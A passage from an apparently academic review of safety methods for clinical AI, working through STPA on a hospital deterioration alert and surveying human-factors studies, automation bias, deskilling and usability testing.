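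This argument rests mainly on past disasters in other industries, such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Kroll and colleagues present no trial in which system-level analysis made an AI product safer. They regard it as an open question how well STAMP applies to AI and whether its methods need to change for software that learns its behaviour from examples.

### Losses and hazards on the ward

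STPA is the method that engineers use to apply STAMP before an accident has happened. It has four steps, which they repeat as the design changes. They begin by listing losses, meaning outcomes that the people with a stake in the system will not accept. A loss can be broader than harm in the sense used so far, and may include damage to a hospital's reputation or finances. Two are enough for the ward alert:

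- L1: A patient dies or suffers lasting injury.
- L2: Nurses burn out.

Next come the hazards, in the STPA sense of the word:

- H1: A patient is deteriorating and no clinician who could act knows it (L1).
- H2: Nurses are answering needless alerts while other patients wait (L1, L2).
- H3: Staff are treating an old score as a current one (L1).

The illness itself is not on the list, because nobody who designs or runs the alert can prevent it. Dobbe explains that analysts draw the boundary of the system to include conditions its designers have some control over. They then turn each hazard into a system-level constraint. For H1, the constraint might be that a clinician who can act must learn of any deterioration within 15 minutes.

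### The control structure

In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, placing the controllers with the most authority at the top. Downward arrows represent control actions, and upward arrows represent feedback. A table can present the same information.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Manufacturer | Authorises the product, restricts its use | Test results, adverse-event reports |
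| Manufacturer and supplier | Alert software | Set up the model, release updates, repair faults | Fault reports, any logs the hospital shares |
| Hospital management | Wards and settings | Sets staffing, the alert threshold and the escalation procedure | Incident reports, counts of alerts |
| Nurse in charge | Assignment of nurses | Updates the assignment list | Handover at the end of the shift |
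| Alert software | Response to a high score | Alerts a nurse, calls a doctor after five minutes without an acknowledgement | Measurements, acknowledgements |
| Nurse | The patient's care | Measures, acknowledges alerts, treats, calls a doctor | The patient's condition, scores, alerts |

The table already shows some weak points, mostly in the last column. Two of them contributed to the evening accident. The software gets no confirmation that anyone went to the bedside, and the nurse in charge learns of transfers only at handover. Hospital management could check the alert counts after the evening transfer and see that the alert arrived on time and a nurse acknowledged it. Unless somebody on the ward filed an incident report, the manufacturer and the regulator would never hear of the accident.

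### Unsafe control actions

The third step is to look for contexts in which each control action would lead to a hazard. This can happen in four ways. A controller may fail to give the action, give it when doing so is dangerous, or give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order. A continuous action may also stop too soon or go on too long. This table covers four of the ward's control actions.

| Control action | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
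|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alerts a nurse | No alert goes out when a patient is deteriorating | The alert goes to a nurse who no longer has the patient | The alert goes out long after the deterioration began | The phone stops ringing before anyone has read the alert |
| Nurse acknowledges an alert | The nurse goes to the bedside without acknowledging, and the software calls a doctor needlessly | The nurse acknowledges when nobody is going to the bedside | The nurse acknowledges before reading which patient it concerns | Does not apply, because a tap has no duration |
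| Nurse takes extra measurements | The nurse takes none from a deteriorating patient whose last score was low | The nurse takes them from a stable patient while a sicker one waits | The nurse takes them only after finishing the ordinary round | The nurse stops when the score falls, although the patient is still unstable |
| Manufacturer updates the model | No update follows when the hospital begins admitting a new group of patients | The update raises every score while the hospital keeps its old threshold | The update reaches the ward before anyone has told the staff | The manufacturer halts a staged release halfway, so the same score means different things on two wards |

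Thomas and colleagues write every entry in a fixed form: source, type, control action and context. One entry for the evening transfer is that the surgical nurse (source) provides (type) an acknowledgement (control action) when nobody is going to the bedside (context). The context matters most, because the same acknowledgement is safe when a colleague is already on the way.

### Loss scenarios

In the fourth step, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur. They also look for ways a correct action might never take effect. Thomas and colleagues divide the scenarios into four classes according to where in the control loop the problem lies. Each of the following could leave a transferred patient without help.

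| Class | What goes wrong | Scenario on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The feedback is adequate, but the controller acts unsafely | The screen shows that nobody else has the alert, but the surgical nurse clears it out of habit |
| Feedback path | The controller does not learn what the situation is | The screen does not show who else has the alert, so the surgical nurse assumes that the medical ward has it too |
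| Control path | A safe action does not reach its target | A nurse taps "call doctor", but the phone has lost its connection |
| Controlled process | The action arrives but does not have the intended effect | The doctor receives the call in the middle of another emergency and cannot come |

The original accident fits the feedback-path scenario. Separating the classes is useful because they need different remedies. Showing who else has received an alert would help the nurse who made a reasonable but false assumption, but it would do little for a nurse who clears alerts by habit, usually because there are too many alerts.

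### Constraints that no model test would produce

From the scenarios, the analysts derive safety constraints and give each one to somebody who can enforce it. With invented time limits, the ward's list could include these:

- The five-minute timer must keep running until a named clinician confirms being at the bedside (manufacturer).
- From the moment a patient changes wards, alerts must go to the nurse in charge of the new ward until the assignment list is up to date (manufacturer and hospital).
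- Nurses must measure every patient on a fixed schedule, however low the last score was (hospital).
- An update that shifts the scores must not go live until the hospital has reviewed its threshold and told the wards (manufacturer and hospital).
- If the doctor on call does not accept a call within three minutes, it must pass to a second doctor (hospital).

Testing the model compares its scores with patients' outcomes, so even a perfect result would not show whether any of the five constraints is met. Once someone has written the constraints down, however, they are ordinary requirements, and engineers can verify several of them with component methods. For example, a model checker could prove that the timer never stops early. STPA and component verification are therefore complementary, and the disagreement is about which deserves most of the effort.

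New constraints can also cause new problems. A nurse who has to confirm that they are at the bedside may do so from the corridor to silence the phone. The analysts would therefore add the confirmation to the control structure and repeat the steps.

The worked example makes STPA look better than it is, because the accident was known before the analysis began. With the four types, an analyst routinely asks when an acknowledgement would be dangerous, but still needs to know that patients move in the evening and that the list changes later. Experiments have compared how many hazards different methods find and how closely separate teams agree.

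### Decision support at the Department of Veterans Affairs

In an analysis published in September 2025, Thomas and colleagues applied STPA on a much larger scale to a working system, the clinical decision support software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to military veterans. The software checks patients' records against about 4,000 rules, then shows alerts, recommends doses or blocks an order. As described in the analysis, it contains no trained model. Its "model rules", about a third of the total, are standard rules supplied by the vendor of the record system.

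To finish within the contract period, the team analysed only four controllers in detail: the health IT team that writes and maintains the rules, the decision-support software, the clinicians, and the clinical councils, which are groups of specialists who request new rules. The control structure also includes administrators, regulators, payers and the vendor, but the team did not analyse their control actions.

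The appendices list 120 unsafe control actions: 58 by the health IT team, 30 by the software, 26 by clinicians and 6 by the clinical councils. People and organisations account for three-quarters of the total, partly because the analysis covered 13 kinds of action by the IT team and only 6 by the software. The appendices also give 29 loss scenarios, which explain 13 of the unsafe control actions. Thomas and colleagues do not regard either list as complete.

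Some of the scenarios concern technical faults. When the servers are overloaded, the software may silently skip its checks, and clinicians cannot tell whether an alert is missing or was not needed. The software may also compare a new drug with those already in the record but not with another drug in the same order. Other scenarios involve no technical fault. Alerts about serious and trivial matters can look the same, so a clinician who has dismissed dozens of trivial ones may dismiss a serious one. A doctor may type a patient's herbal remedy into a free-text note, unaware that the rules cannot process it.

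Thomas and colleagues traced the scenarios to seven systemic factors.

| Systemic factor | Example from the VA |
|---|---|
| Unused, delayed or missing feedback | Detailed rule logs disappear after 30 days, and no group monitors false alerts |
| Reacting to problems instead of looking for them | The IT team learns of a broken rule mainly when a clinician chooses to report it |
| Limited resources | Three or four people manage about 4,000 rules |
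| Inadequate oversight | Neither the vendor nor the VA carries out an effective hazard analysis, and no government rule appears to require one |
| Competing priorities | A rule that updates a patient's dosing weight helps hospital wards but disrupts chemotherapy plans |
| No clinical owner for the rules | Nobody has a formal duty to check that a rule still works and matches current guidelines |
| Little learning from past events | The IT team does not receive the findings of investigations into adverse events |

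The chemotherapy example shows how a rule can work as written and still create a hazard. Doctors on hospital wards often forget to enter a dosing weight, so a rule that copies in the latest measurement helps them. But cancer specialists want the weight to stay fixed throughout a course of treatment. After a patient's routine visit to another clinic, the rule changes the weight, and somebody has to review the treatment plan by hand.

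Thomas and colleagues mainly recommend giving the rules a formal owner, who would track changes in guidelines, measure whether each rule helps, and watch for side effects. This role should survive staff turnover and reorganisation. They also want hazard and human-factors analysis before use, a reliable way for the vendor to announce updates, enough staff to look for problems in advance, and adverse-event investigations that consider whether a rule contributed.

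These findings are detailed and plausible, but they do not measure how well STPA works. Many of the scenarios came from interviews with VA experts, so people there already knew about some of the problems. The team included two of the method's developers, did not compare STPA with another method, and did not report whether patients became safer. The analysis was most clearly useful in connecting problems that different groups knew about separately and in identifying a duty that nobody had.

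Most of the seven factors do not depend on how the software reaches its conclusions. A hospital could install a trained model and still have no one to review its false alerts. Clinicians also could not tell that the model was out of date by reading it, as they can with a written rule.

### Adapting STPA to trained models

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three AI systems: one that warns of late-onset sepsis in premature babies, an insulin controller that learns by trial and error, and software that generates images for storyboards. They found that STPA's four steps carried over with few changes. They set out their adaptation in a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), meant for people with no training in system safety.

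The main change is that the control structure covers the making of the model as well as its use. Rismani and colleagues drew three separate diagrams for each case. For the sepsis warning, these cover data collection, model building and use by clinicians. Analysts can therefore treat a development decision as a control action. In the sepsis case, the data team might choose input variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of infection. The trained model would then be using a shortcut, much like a deterioration model that relies on the time of a blood test. A data engineer might find the same fault by testing, but the control diagram also shows which team made the choice and what information it lacked. A common problem across the cases was that the people who built a model had no channel back to those who had created its data.

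Rismani and colleagues also had to decide whether the sepsis warning informs the doctor or controls the doctor. If the doctor can ignore it, the warning is feedback and the doctor sits above the software in the diagram. If the hospital requires a response, the warning is a control action and the software sits above the doctor. The same choice applies to the ward alert, where the control structure above puts the software over the nurse. That is right only if the escalation procedure requires the nurse to respond. A hospital could change this requirement by editing one sentence of the procedure, without the manufacturer knowing, and so change which errors are dangerous. A nurse required to respond to every alert might leave a sicker patient to do so, while a nurse allowed to ignore alerts might miss a genuine one.

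Trained models are difficult to analyze with STPA. Developers control a model's data and design, but they do not fully control what it learns and sometimes do not understand it. Analysts therefore cannot describe the model's inner workings as they would a conventional controller's. Rismani and colleagues also note that STPA represents every relationship as control and feedback, which poorly describes two doctors reaching a decision together.

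The evidence for PHASE comes from its creators' own use of it. For the sepsis case, the lead author relied mainly on a published article and a preliminary meeting with a developer. Four graduate students tested an early draft of the guideline. This shows that people can apply STPA to a trained model, but not that newcomers would do it well or that the results would prevent injuries.

### Clinicians and computer-aided diagnosis

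A narrower system boundary produces different findings. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) analyses the exchange between a clinician and software that suggests a diagnosis and explains it, leaving out poor data and algorithm failures. It identifies 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios. These include a clinician accepting a wrong diagnosis without checking it, or dismissing a correct one out of distrust. A technically correct explanation can also mislead a clinician who reasons about the case differently.

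This analysis led to six design guidelines. The software should explain its outputs clearly, show its status and confidence, answer requests for more detail, encourage neither too much trust nor too little, point out conflicts between explanations, and keep the clinician's mental workload low. Each guideline is linked to particular unsafe control actions, so a designer who wants to drop a feature can see which hazard it was meant to prevent.

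Hagiwara and colleagues then tried to turn one of these guidelines into a measurement. They compared methods of explaining a model's classifications of 40 images of moles and melanomas. Two of the methods highlight the parts of an image that influenced the result, and the areas they highlighted overlapped by an average of only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two others rank the visual concepts that mattered to the model, and their average similarity was 0.70. The proposed interface would warn the clinician when agreement is low.

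The proposed limits need more work. Hagiwara and colleagues count agreement of 0.4 or less as low, but agreement for the highlighting methods averaged 0.13 with little spread, so most of the 40 images would fall below that limit. A clinician who saw a warning on most images would soon learn to ignore it, which is the kind of hazard the STPA was meant to prevent. Hagiwara and colleagues recognise that several explanations can agree and all reflect the same mistake, and they have not yet tested the interface with clinicians.

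### False data from connected devices

STPA also has a security variant, STPA-Sec, in which analysts consider deliberate interference as a cause of unsafe control actions. It suits medical AI because the final system is often assembled only after sale. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAMD* that patients and hospitals connect the software to sensors, phones and networks from several vendors, usually without security expertise. The manufacturer may therefore secure its own product without knowing what will feed data into it.

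Someone who tampered with a bedside monitor on the ward could make a deteriorating patient look stable. The model would process the false values correctly and give a low score. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, report that 11 of the 15 AI devices they examined were vulnerable to this kind of false data, and conclude that securing only the AI device is not enough. They also found that the public summaries for more than 65% of FDA-authorised AI devices they reviewed described either no method of assessing security risks or one they considered inadequate, though manufacturers may have done more than their summaries mention.

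Finding these weaknesses by hand is slow because analysts have to look up known flaws in every connected product. Hallajiyan and colleagues built a tool, SAMD, that uses language models for part of this work, and tried it on five FDA-cleared devices. It retrieved 165 records of known flaws and marked 57 as possible routes for false data. Human reviewers confirmed 36 of these. They also checked 22 of the 108 records the tool had rejected and found no missed cases.

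The tool then wrote an attack scenario for each confirmed flaw. Two other language models judged these scenarios, and Hallajiyan and colleagues report an average accuracy of 95.3%. That average weights each device equally, and four devices scored 100% with few scenarios each. Across all scenarios, accuracy drops to about 89%, because roughly four of the 17 for an eye-screening device were wrong. Hallajiyan and colleagues recommend that a person review the results. The tool is also limited to what the documents mention, and manufacturers keep many technical details confidential.

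### Mistaking a finished analysis for a safe system

Kroll and colleagues favour STAMP, but they warn that people may take a completed analysis as proof of safety. An analysis is valid only for the system as the analysts drew it. If the ward's control structure leaves out temporary nurses who have no hospital phone, the tables will not show that alerts cannot reach them. A more detailed analysis can be more misleading, because a reader who sees 120 carefully worded unsafe control actions may assume that the analysts thought of everything. Kroll and colleagues see the same danger in documentation and audits, which organisations can complete for show without acting on the results.

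Proponents of STPA largely accept the point. Dobbe writes that people can apply any safety tool, including STPA, irresponsibly, and Hagiwara and colleagues state that no hazard analysis can guarantee completeness. Rismani and colleagues warn that a poor analysis can give outsiders false assurance or help to justify an unsafe design. They want industry standards for what counts as a good analysis, and ways to hold analysts accountable.

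Their more substantial answer is that the analysis should continue after release. Dobbe cites Leveson's view that feedback during operation has two purposes, to find flaws in the original hazard analysis and to detect unsafe changes before they lead to a loss. Audits, accident investigations and staff reports all provide such feedback. On the ward, a report that a temporary nurse had missed an alert would show that the control structure was wrong, and the analysts would correct it.

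Leveson has also answered a separate criticism, which goes back to the sociologist Charles Perrow, that each added safeguard complicates a system and so creates new ways for it to fail. According to Kroll and colleagues, Leveson replies that added controls help when engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep the controls and the model consistent. Removing the hazard is better still. A monitor that compares the patient's bed with the nurse's ward adds another alarm that somebody has to handle. Routing alerts by bed makes that alarm unnecessary, because the software no longer depends on the assignment list. Leveson's reply concerns the design of safeguards, though, and does not help a reader judge whether an analysis is complete.

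Feedback during operation can correct a faulty analysis only if the organisation collects it and somebody has time to use it. At the VA, detailed logs were kept for only 30 days, reporting was voluntary, and investigators did not send their findings to the team that maintained the rules. A hospital in that position could complete an STPA, miss an important hazard, and see no sign of the mistake until a patient was injured.

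## The view that safety depends on how people work with the product

A control structure shows what nurses should do and what information should reach them. Human factors specialists, who study how people work with equipment and each other, would want to watch a few night shifts before relying on such a diagram. They would put most of the risk-management effort into understanding how staff actually do the job and making the product fit the way they work.

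### Work as staff do it

A ward's procedure might require nurses to enter each patient's measurements immediately. In practice, a nurse may write six patients' results on paper and type them in later, because the only free computer is at the end of the corridor. Human factors specialists call the procedure "work as imagined" and what the nurse actually does "work as done".

In an early field study in 2018 and 2019, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed nurses in 11 Thai clinics using software that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The software had performed well on stored images, but in the clinics it rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade, partly because nurses often had no dark room to take them in. Slow internet connections also delayed results. Sujan, White and colleagues (2022) cite this study in *Stakeholder perceptions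 of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* as one of the few that followed such tools in real use. They note that these studies generally show less improvement than tests on past records suggest.

Departures from procedure can also protect patients. Resilience engineering, a branch of safety research, studies how staff keep work safe when conditions change. For example, a surgical nurse who gets an alert about a transferred patient might phone the new ward on most evenings. Someone investigating the evening transfer would see only the one time nobody phoned, but someone who had watched twenty transfers would know that the ward depended on those calls. A designer needs to know this too, because nurses might stop phoning if the screen seems to show that a colleague has the alert.

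### The SEIPS work-system model

The Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) produced a widely used model of work in health care. *A SEIPS-Based Analysis to Understand Safety Culture During Postpartum Hemorrhage* lists the model's six elements, and the last column applies them to the ward alert.

| Element | What it covers | On the ward at night |
|---|---|---|
| People | Skills, abilities and limitations | A temporary nurse does not know that a score may be hours old |
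| Tasks | What people do to reach their goals | Alerts arrive during the drug round, when interruptions cause errors |
| Tools and technologies | Devices, software, paper | The phone, the ward screen and a handwritten handover sheet |
| Physical environment | Layout, noise, lighting | Nurses in the side rooms cannot see the screen |
| Organisation | Procedures, management, culture | Doctors complain when a nurse calls them for nothing |
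| External environment | Laws, standards, payment rules | The regulator has restricted the product to adults |

These elements shape the processes of care, which produce outcomes for patients and staff. An analyst looks mainly at how the elements combine. For example, a silent phone matters more when the nurse is in a side room, and even more if the nurse also hesitates to call a doctor. A later version, SEIPS 2.0, counts patients and families among the people doing the work, so it would include a visitor who notices that a patient has become confused. It also covers adaptation, or how the whole system changes when somebody introduces a new practice.

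SEIPS helps a team avoid leaving out something important, but it does not explain how an accident can develop during ordinary work. To study that, human factors specialists can use the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed.

### How FRAM traces ordinary variation

FRAM analysts first list the functions, which are the activities a job needs, and describe each by up to six aspects. For the function "answer an alert", the input is the phone message that starts it, and the output is an examined patient. A precondition is that the nurse has logged in. The resources are the nurse's time and a working monitor, the control is the escalation procedure, and the time aspect is how soon the nurse must respond. Analysts then link two functions wherever the output of one is an aspect of the other.

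They then ask how each output varies on a normal day. It may come early, late or not at all, and may be more or less precise. Next they trace how these variations combine, then look for ways to manage them.

Suppose the evening round starts 20 minutes late because a patient needed help. The nurse enters all the results together at the end, so three alerts go out within a minute, just as the shift changes. The incoming nurse acknowledges all three to quiet the phone, then visits the patients in bed order and reaches the sickest one last. The ward has coped with late rounds, batched entries and busy handovers many times. This time the late round pushed the batch into the handover, and each variation made the next one worse, which Hollnagel calls resonance.

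An STPA team could find the same problem, but it would tend to look for a controller that failed to enforce a constraint, and might require nurses to enter every measurement within ten minutes. A FRAM team would ask why nurses save up their entries, and might suggest a handheld device for the bedside. It would also want to preserve useful variation, such as an experienced nurse's habit of entering a worrying result before finishing the round. The two methods can be combined, since the ten-minute rule is much more realistic once nurses have the device. FRAM does not give probabilities, so analysts have to judge which of many possible combinations deserve attention.

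### Macrae's five sources of risk

FRAM follows one job closely, while *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) also covers the organisations around it, including developers and regulators. Macrae first built his framework, SOTEC, from 48 public reports on the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. He then extended it to health care through 40 interviews with 35 people in England, 17 of them regulators or standard-setters. The framework has five domains, and Macrae pairs each pattern of risk with something that could counter it.

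| Domain | A risk that interviewees described | What could counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | A clinic reorganises care around one tool and cannot replace it when it fails | Give the tool a narrow function that staff can audit |
| Organisational | Staff must supervise the software without suitable training or support | Train them to supervise it and let them override it |
| Technological | A model reports high confidence in a wrong answer | Make clear which problems the tool cannot detect |
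| Epistemic (what people know and can learn) | The software changes faster than anyone can learn how it fails | Match the pace of updates to the capacity for review |
| Cultural | People assume that existing checks will catch the errors | Design the work on the assumption that the tool will miss things |

The health-care interviews added two patterns to those from the crash: bias built into the data and exaggerated claims about what a product can do. They are weaker as a test of the framework, because Macrae sorted the answers using the framework's categories. They date from 2019 to 2021 and record what experienced people worried about, not how often those things happened.

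### What intensive-care staff expected of an AI pump

In 2019, Sujan and colleagues interviewed 26 people about an infusion pump that would use AI to control a diabetic patient's insulin in intensive care. They were 4 former patients, 13 hospital staff, 5 technology developers and 4 regulators. The scenario ranged from manual control, with about 70 pieces of information to check by hand, to a pump that adjusts the dose itself within set limits.

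One expected benefit of automation was that nurses would have more time. A nurse disagreed, explaining that staff adjust the pump while assessing the patient, so automation "would probably only free up seconds". It might also remove an occasion to look at the patient and talk to the family. A time-and-motion analysis of pump adjustments could easily miss this.

Staff also wanted to keep their clinical skills, to be able to override the pump, and to receive alerts that kept them aware of what it was doing. But Sujan and colleagues cite an estimate that one professional in intensive care may hear more than 1,000 alarms in a shift. Another staff member asked when the pump should alert someone to a problem. If blood sugar stayed high at 4 ml of insulin an hour, would the pump increase the rate to 6, 8 or 12 before alerting anyone? That question could become a product requirement with little change.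 Nobody interviewed had used such a pump, so the study is more useful for finding questions like this than for predicting behaviour.

TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) describes a newer attempt to turn such concerns into advice for manufacturers. Rebecca Mathias and colleagues published the guide in the journal *NEJM AI*. It covers seven risks:

- users misread the output
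- they trust the product too much or too little
- they accept its recommendations uncritically
- they lose skills
- the technology causes them stress
- they begin using it for purposes outside its intended use
- they make errors after an update or a change of operating mode

The group recommends stating who will use the device, in what setting, and which tasks the person and the software will each do. It also calls for clear outputs, training, a safe fallback and monitoring of how people use the device after it is sold. Mathias and colleagues still have to test these recommendations in pilot projects, but researchers have studied several of the risks in experiments.

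### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to do nothing because the system has raised no alarm.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments on both errors. In one, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggested rating was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In another experiment, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71% without prompts and 39%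 with them.

Both experiments included far more errors than a clinic would normally see, and no patient depended on the answers. They show that wrong advice can mislead skilled people, but not how often this happens at work. Advice attributed to a person can have the same effect. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

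Training alone may not be enough to protect users from wrong AI advice. In a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, those who received advice containing deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the training helped. Changing the display looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was seriously wrong in three of them. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each case, which the researchers derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. But if those models make the same mistake as ChatGPT-5.1,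 the rating could be green when the advice is wrong.

### People and AI compared with either alone

AI assistance can improve results despite automation bias. Sánchez reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that assigned about 106,000 women to mammography with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common. AI support helped less in open-ended diagnosis. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a median score of 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4, 74% for physicians without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can quickly check a marked spot on an image, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning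 as making one, though no trial has tested that explanation directly.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person would do better than about 70% of unassisted people. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone. Results varied widely between experiments. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the human checks on their work were small.

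Vaccaro and colleagues excluded simple predictive models, and therefore much software like the ward alert. Their earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), covered mostly such conventional AI and found the same pattern. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), human-AI combinations in that review outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better than the AI, and underperformed the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

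Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out when a human and a machine together can outperform either alone. Their conditions depend on who corrects whose mistakes. In an example with invented numbers, the nurse and the model each judge whether each of 1,000 patients is deteriorating, and the nurse then makes the final decision.

| Who was right at first | Patients | Final decision right |
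|---|---|---|
| Both | 740 | 740 |
| Only the nurse | 60 | 30 |
| Only the model | 160 | 120 |
| Neither | 40 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **890** |

The nurse alone would judge 800 patients correctly, and the model alone would judge 900 correctly. Together they judge 890 correctly, because the nurse corrects 30 of the model's errors but overrides it 40 times when it was right. They do better together than the model alone only if the nurse's corrections outnumber these mistaken overrides.

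A nurse who always followed the model would make 900 correct decisions, but would no longer correct any of its errors. Higher average accuracy can therefore mean losing that safeguard. Campagner and colleagues found a related pattern in seven clinical case studies, which they call a "dominance trap", where people may stop correcting a model that performs much better than they do. Counting correct decisions also gives all errors equal weight, although missing a deteriorating patient is usually far worse than making a needless visit. A hospital could reasonably prefer the combination that scores 890 if it misses fewer of the sickest patients.

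### Loss of skill

A person who has relied on software for months may do worse when it is unavailable. The direct evidence is mixed and comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight polyps on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Sánchez reviews, examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the procedures done before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of those done in the three months afterwards. Differences between the patients or between the two periods could explain part of the fall.

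*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian study that was planned in advance. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
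|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The inexperienced doctors improved while they had it, but after its removal they showed no clear gain once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. These results are evidence against a large, general loss of skill, but they do not refute the Polish result, because the two teams measured different things and three of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. AI also remained in routine use where the Polish doctors worked, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. A ward nurse whose alerts fail for one night is in a situation closer to that of the Polish doctors, but neither study shows whether nurses become worse at noticing that a patient is deteriorating.

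### When a human in the loop reduces risk

Manufacturers often count a clinician's review as a risk control. One developer told Macrae that the risks were minimal because "no one is going to deploy AI without supervision". In an FMEA, a team that accepted this argument would lower the detection score, which would lower the risk priority number. The reduction is justified only if the clinician can catch the error and prevent the harm.

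| The person must | What this requires | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| See the problem | Information that does not come from the model, and a sign that the software is working | The nurse can see the patient, the raw measurements and the age of the score |
| Know what it means | The skill to judge without the software, and knowledge of its weak spots | The nurse knows that beta-blockers can make a score falsely low |
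| Be able to act | Authority, a practical way to override, and enough colleagues | The nurse can call a doctor without an alert, and someone covers the other patients |
| Act in time | Noticing, deciding and acting take less time than the harm does | The nurse and doctor reach the patient before the injury is permanent |

A team can check the last condition before release by adding up the delays. Suppose an alert takes 1 minute to arrive, the nurse reads it 6 minutes later and reaches the bedside 10 minutes after that, and the doctor comes after another 20 minutes. Help has then taken 37 minutes, which may be soon enough for a slowly developing infection but is far too late for a blocked airway.

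A reviewer can also check only the alerts that a product produces. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. Sánchez reports that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. A nurse checking every alert would have made about seven needless checks for each useful one, and would have received no alert for most patients with sepsis. The nurse could not have discovered the failure rate either, because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time. To measure it, someone has to compare alerts with outcomes across the hospital, including outcomes for patients who never triggered an alert.

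Human oversight is therefore an effective control for some errors but offers almost no protection against others. If the conditions it depends on are not met, naming a clinician as the safeguard may only mean that the clinician gets the blame, as people interviewed by Sujan and colleagues feared.

### Turning local findings into product requirements

Engineers object that the findings of this kind of research apply only to the place studied. An observer may learn that nurses on one ward cannot hear their phones in the side rooms, but the manufacturer sells to 200 hospitals and cannot redesign the product for each. They also object that nobody can verify a requirement such as "support the nurse's awareness". The first objection has merit. *Assessing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of a New System in Clinical Workflows*, for instance, applies SEIPS to a machine-learning tool for ordering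 blood at one Korean hospital and records what staff there expected it to change, so another manufacturer could reuse the study's questions more safely than its findings.

Usability engineering offers a reply. IEC 62366-1, the international standard for medical devices, gives manufacturers a process for turning knowledge about users into requirements and tests. For the ward alert, it might run like this:

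1. Describe the users and the setting, such as a nurse with ten patients, wearing gloves, at three in the morning.
2. Identify possible use errors that could cause harm. One is that a nurse clears an alert in the belief that a colleague has it.
3. Write the scenario in which that happens, including the evening transfer.
4. Set a requirement for the interface. The screen must name everyone who has received the alert and show whether anyone is going to the patient.
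5. Try early designs with a few nurses, and change whatever confuses them.
6. Test the finished interface with representative nurses in a realistic simulation, and investigate every serious error.

The process keeps findings that are likely to apply to many wards, in this case that a nurse cannot tell who else has an alert. Local details, such as where the phones cannot be heard, can go into the installation instructions as points each hospital must check.

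The final test can miss rare errors. If one nurse in ten would make a certain error, a test with 15 nurses has a 79% chance of showing it at least once, but the chance falls to 14% if only one nurse in a hundred would make it. Manufacturers therefore also have to look for rare errors by analysis. The standard excludes deliberate misuse from the manufacturer's responsibility if no reasonable change to the interface could prevent it. It can be hard to tell whether a nurse who confirms being at the bedside while standing in the corridor is misusing the product in this way or reacting sensibly to a badly designed alarm.

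*Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory* criticises the standard's approach for concentrating on laboratory settings. An afternoon's simulation can show whether nurses understand the screen, but not whether they will still read it after three months of false alerts or will have stopped phoning the next ward. To learn this, the manufacturer needs information from hospitals that use the product. Sujan and colleagues' interviewees said that manufacturers have only sporadic contact with their users, often after something has gone wrong.

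## The view that each deployment needs its own safety case

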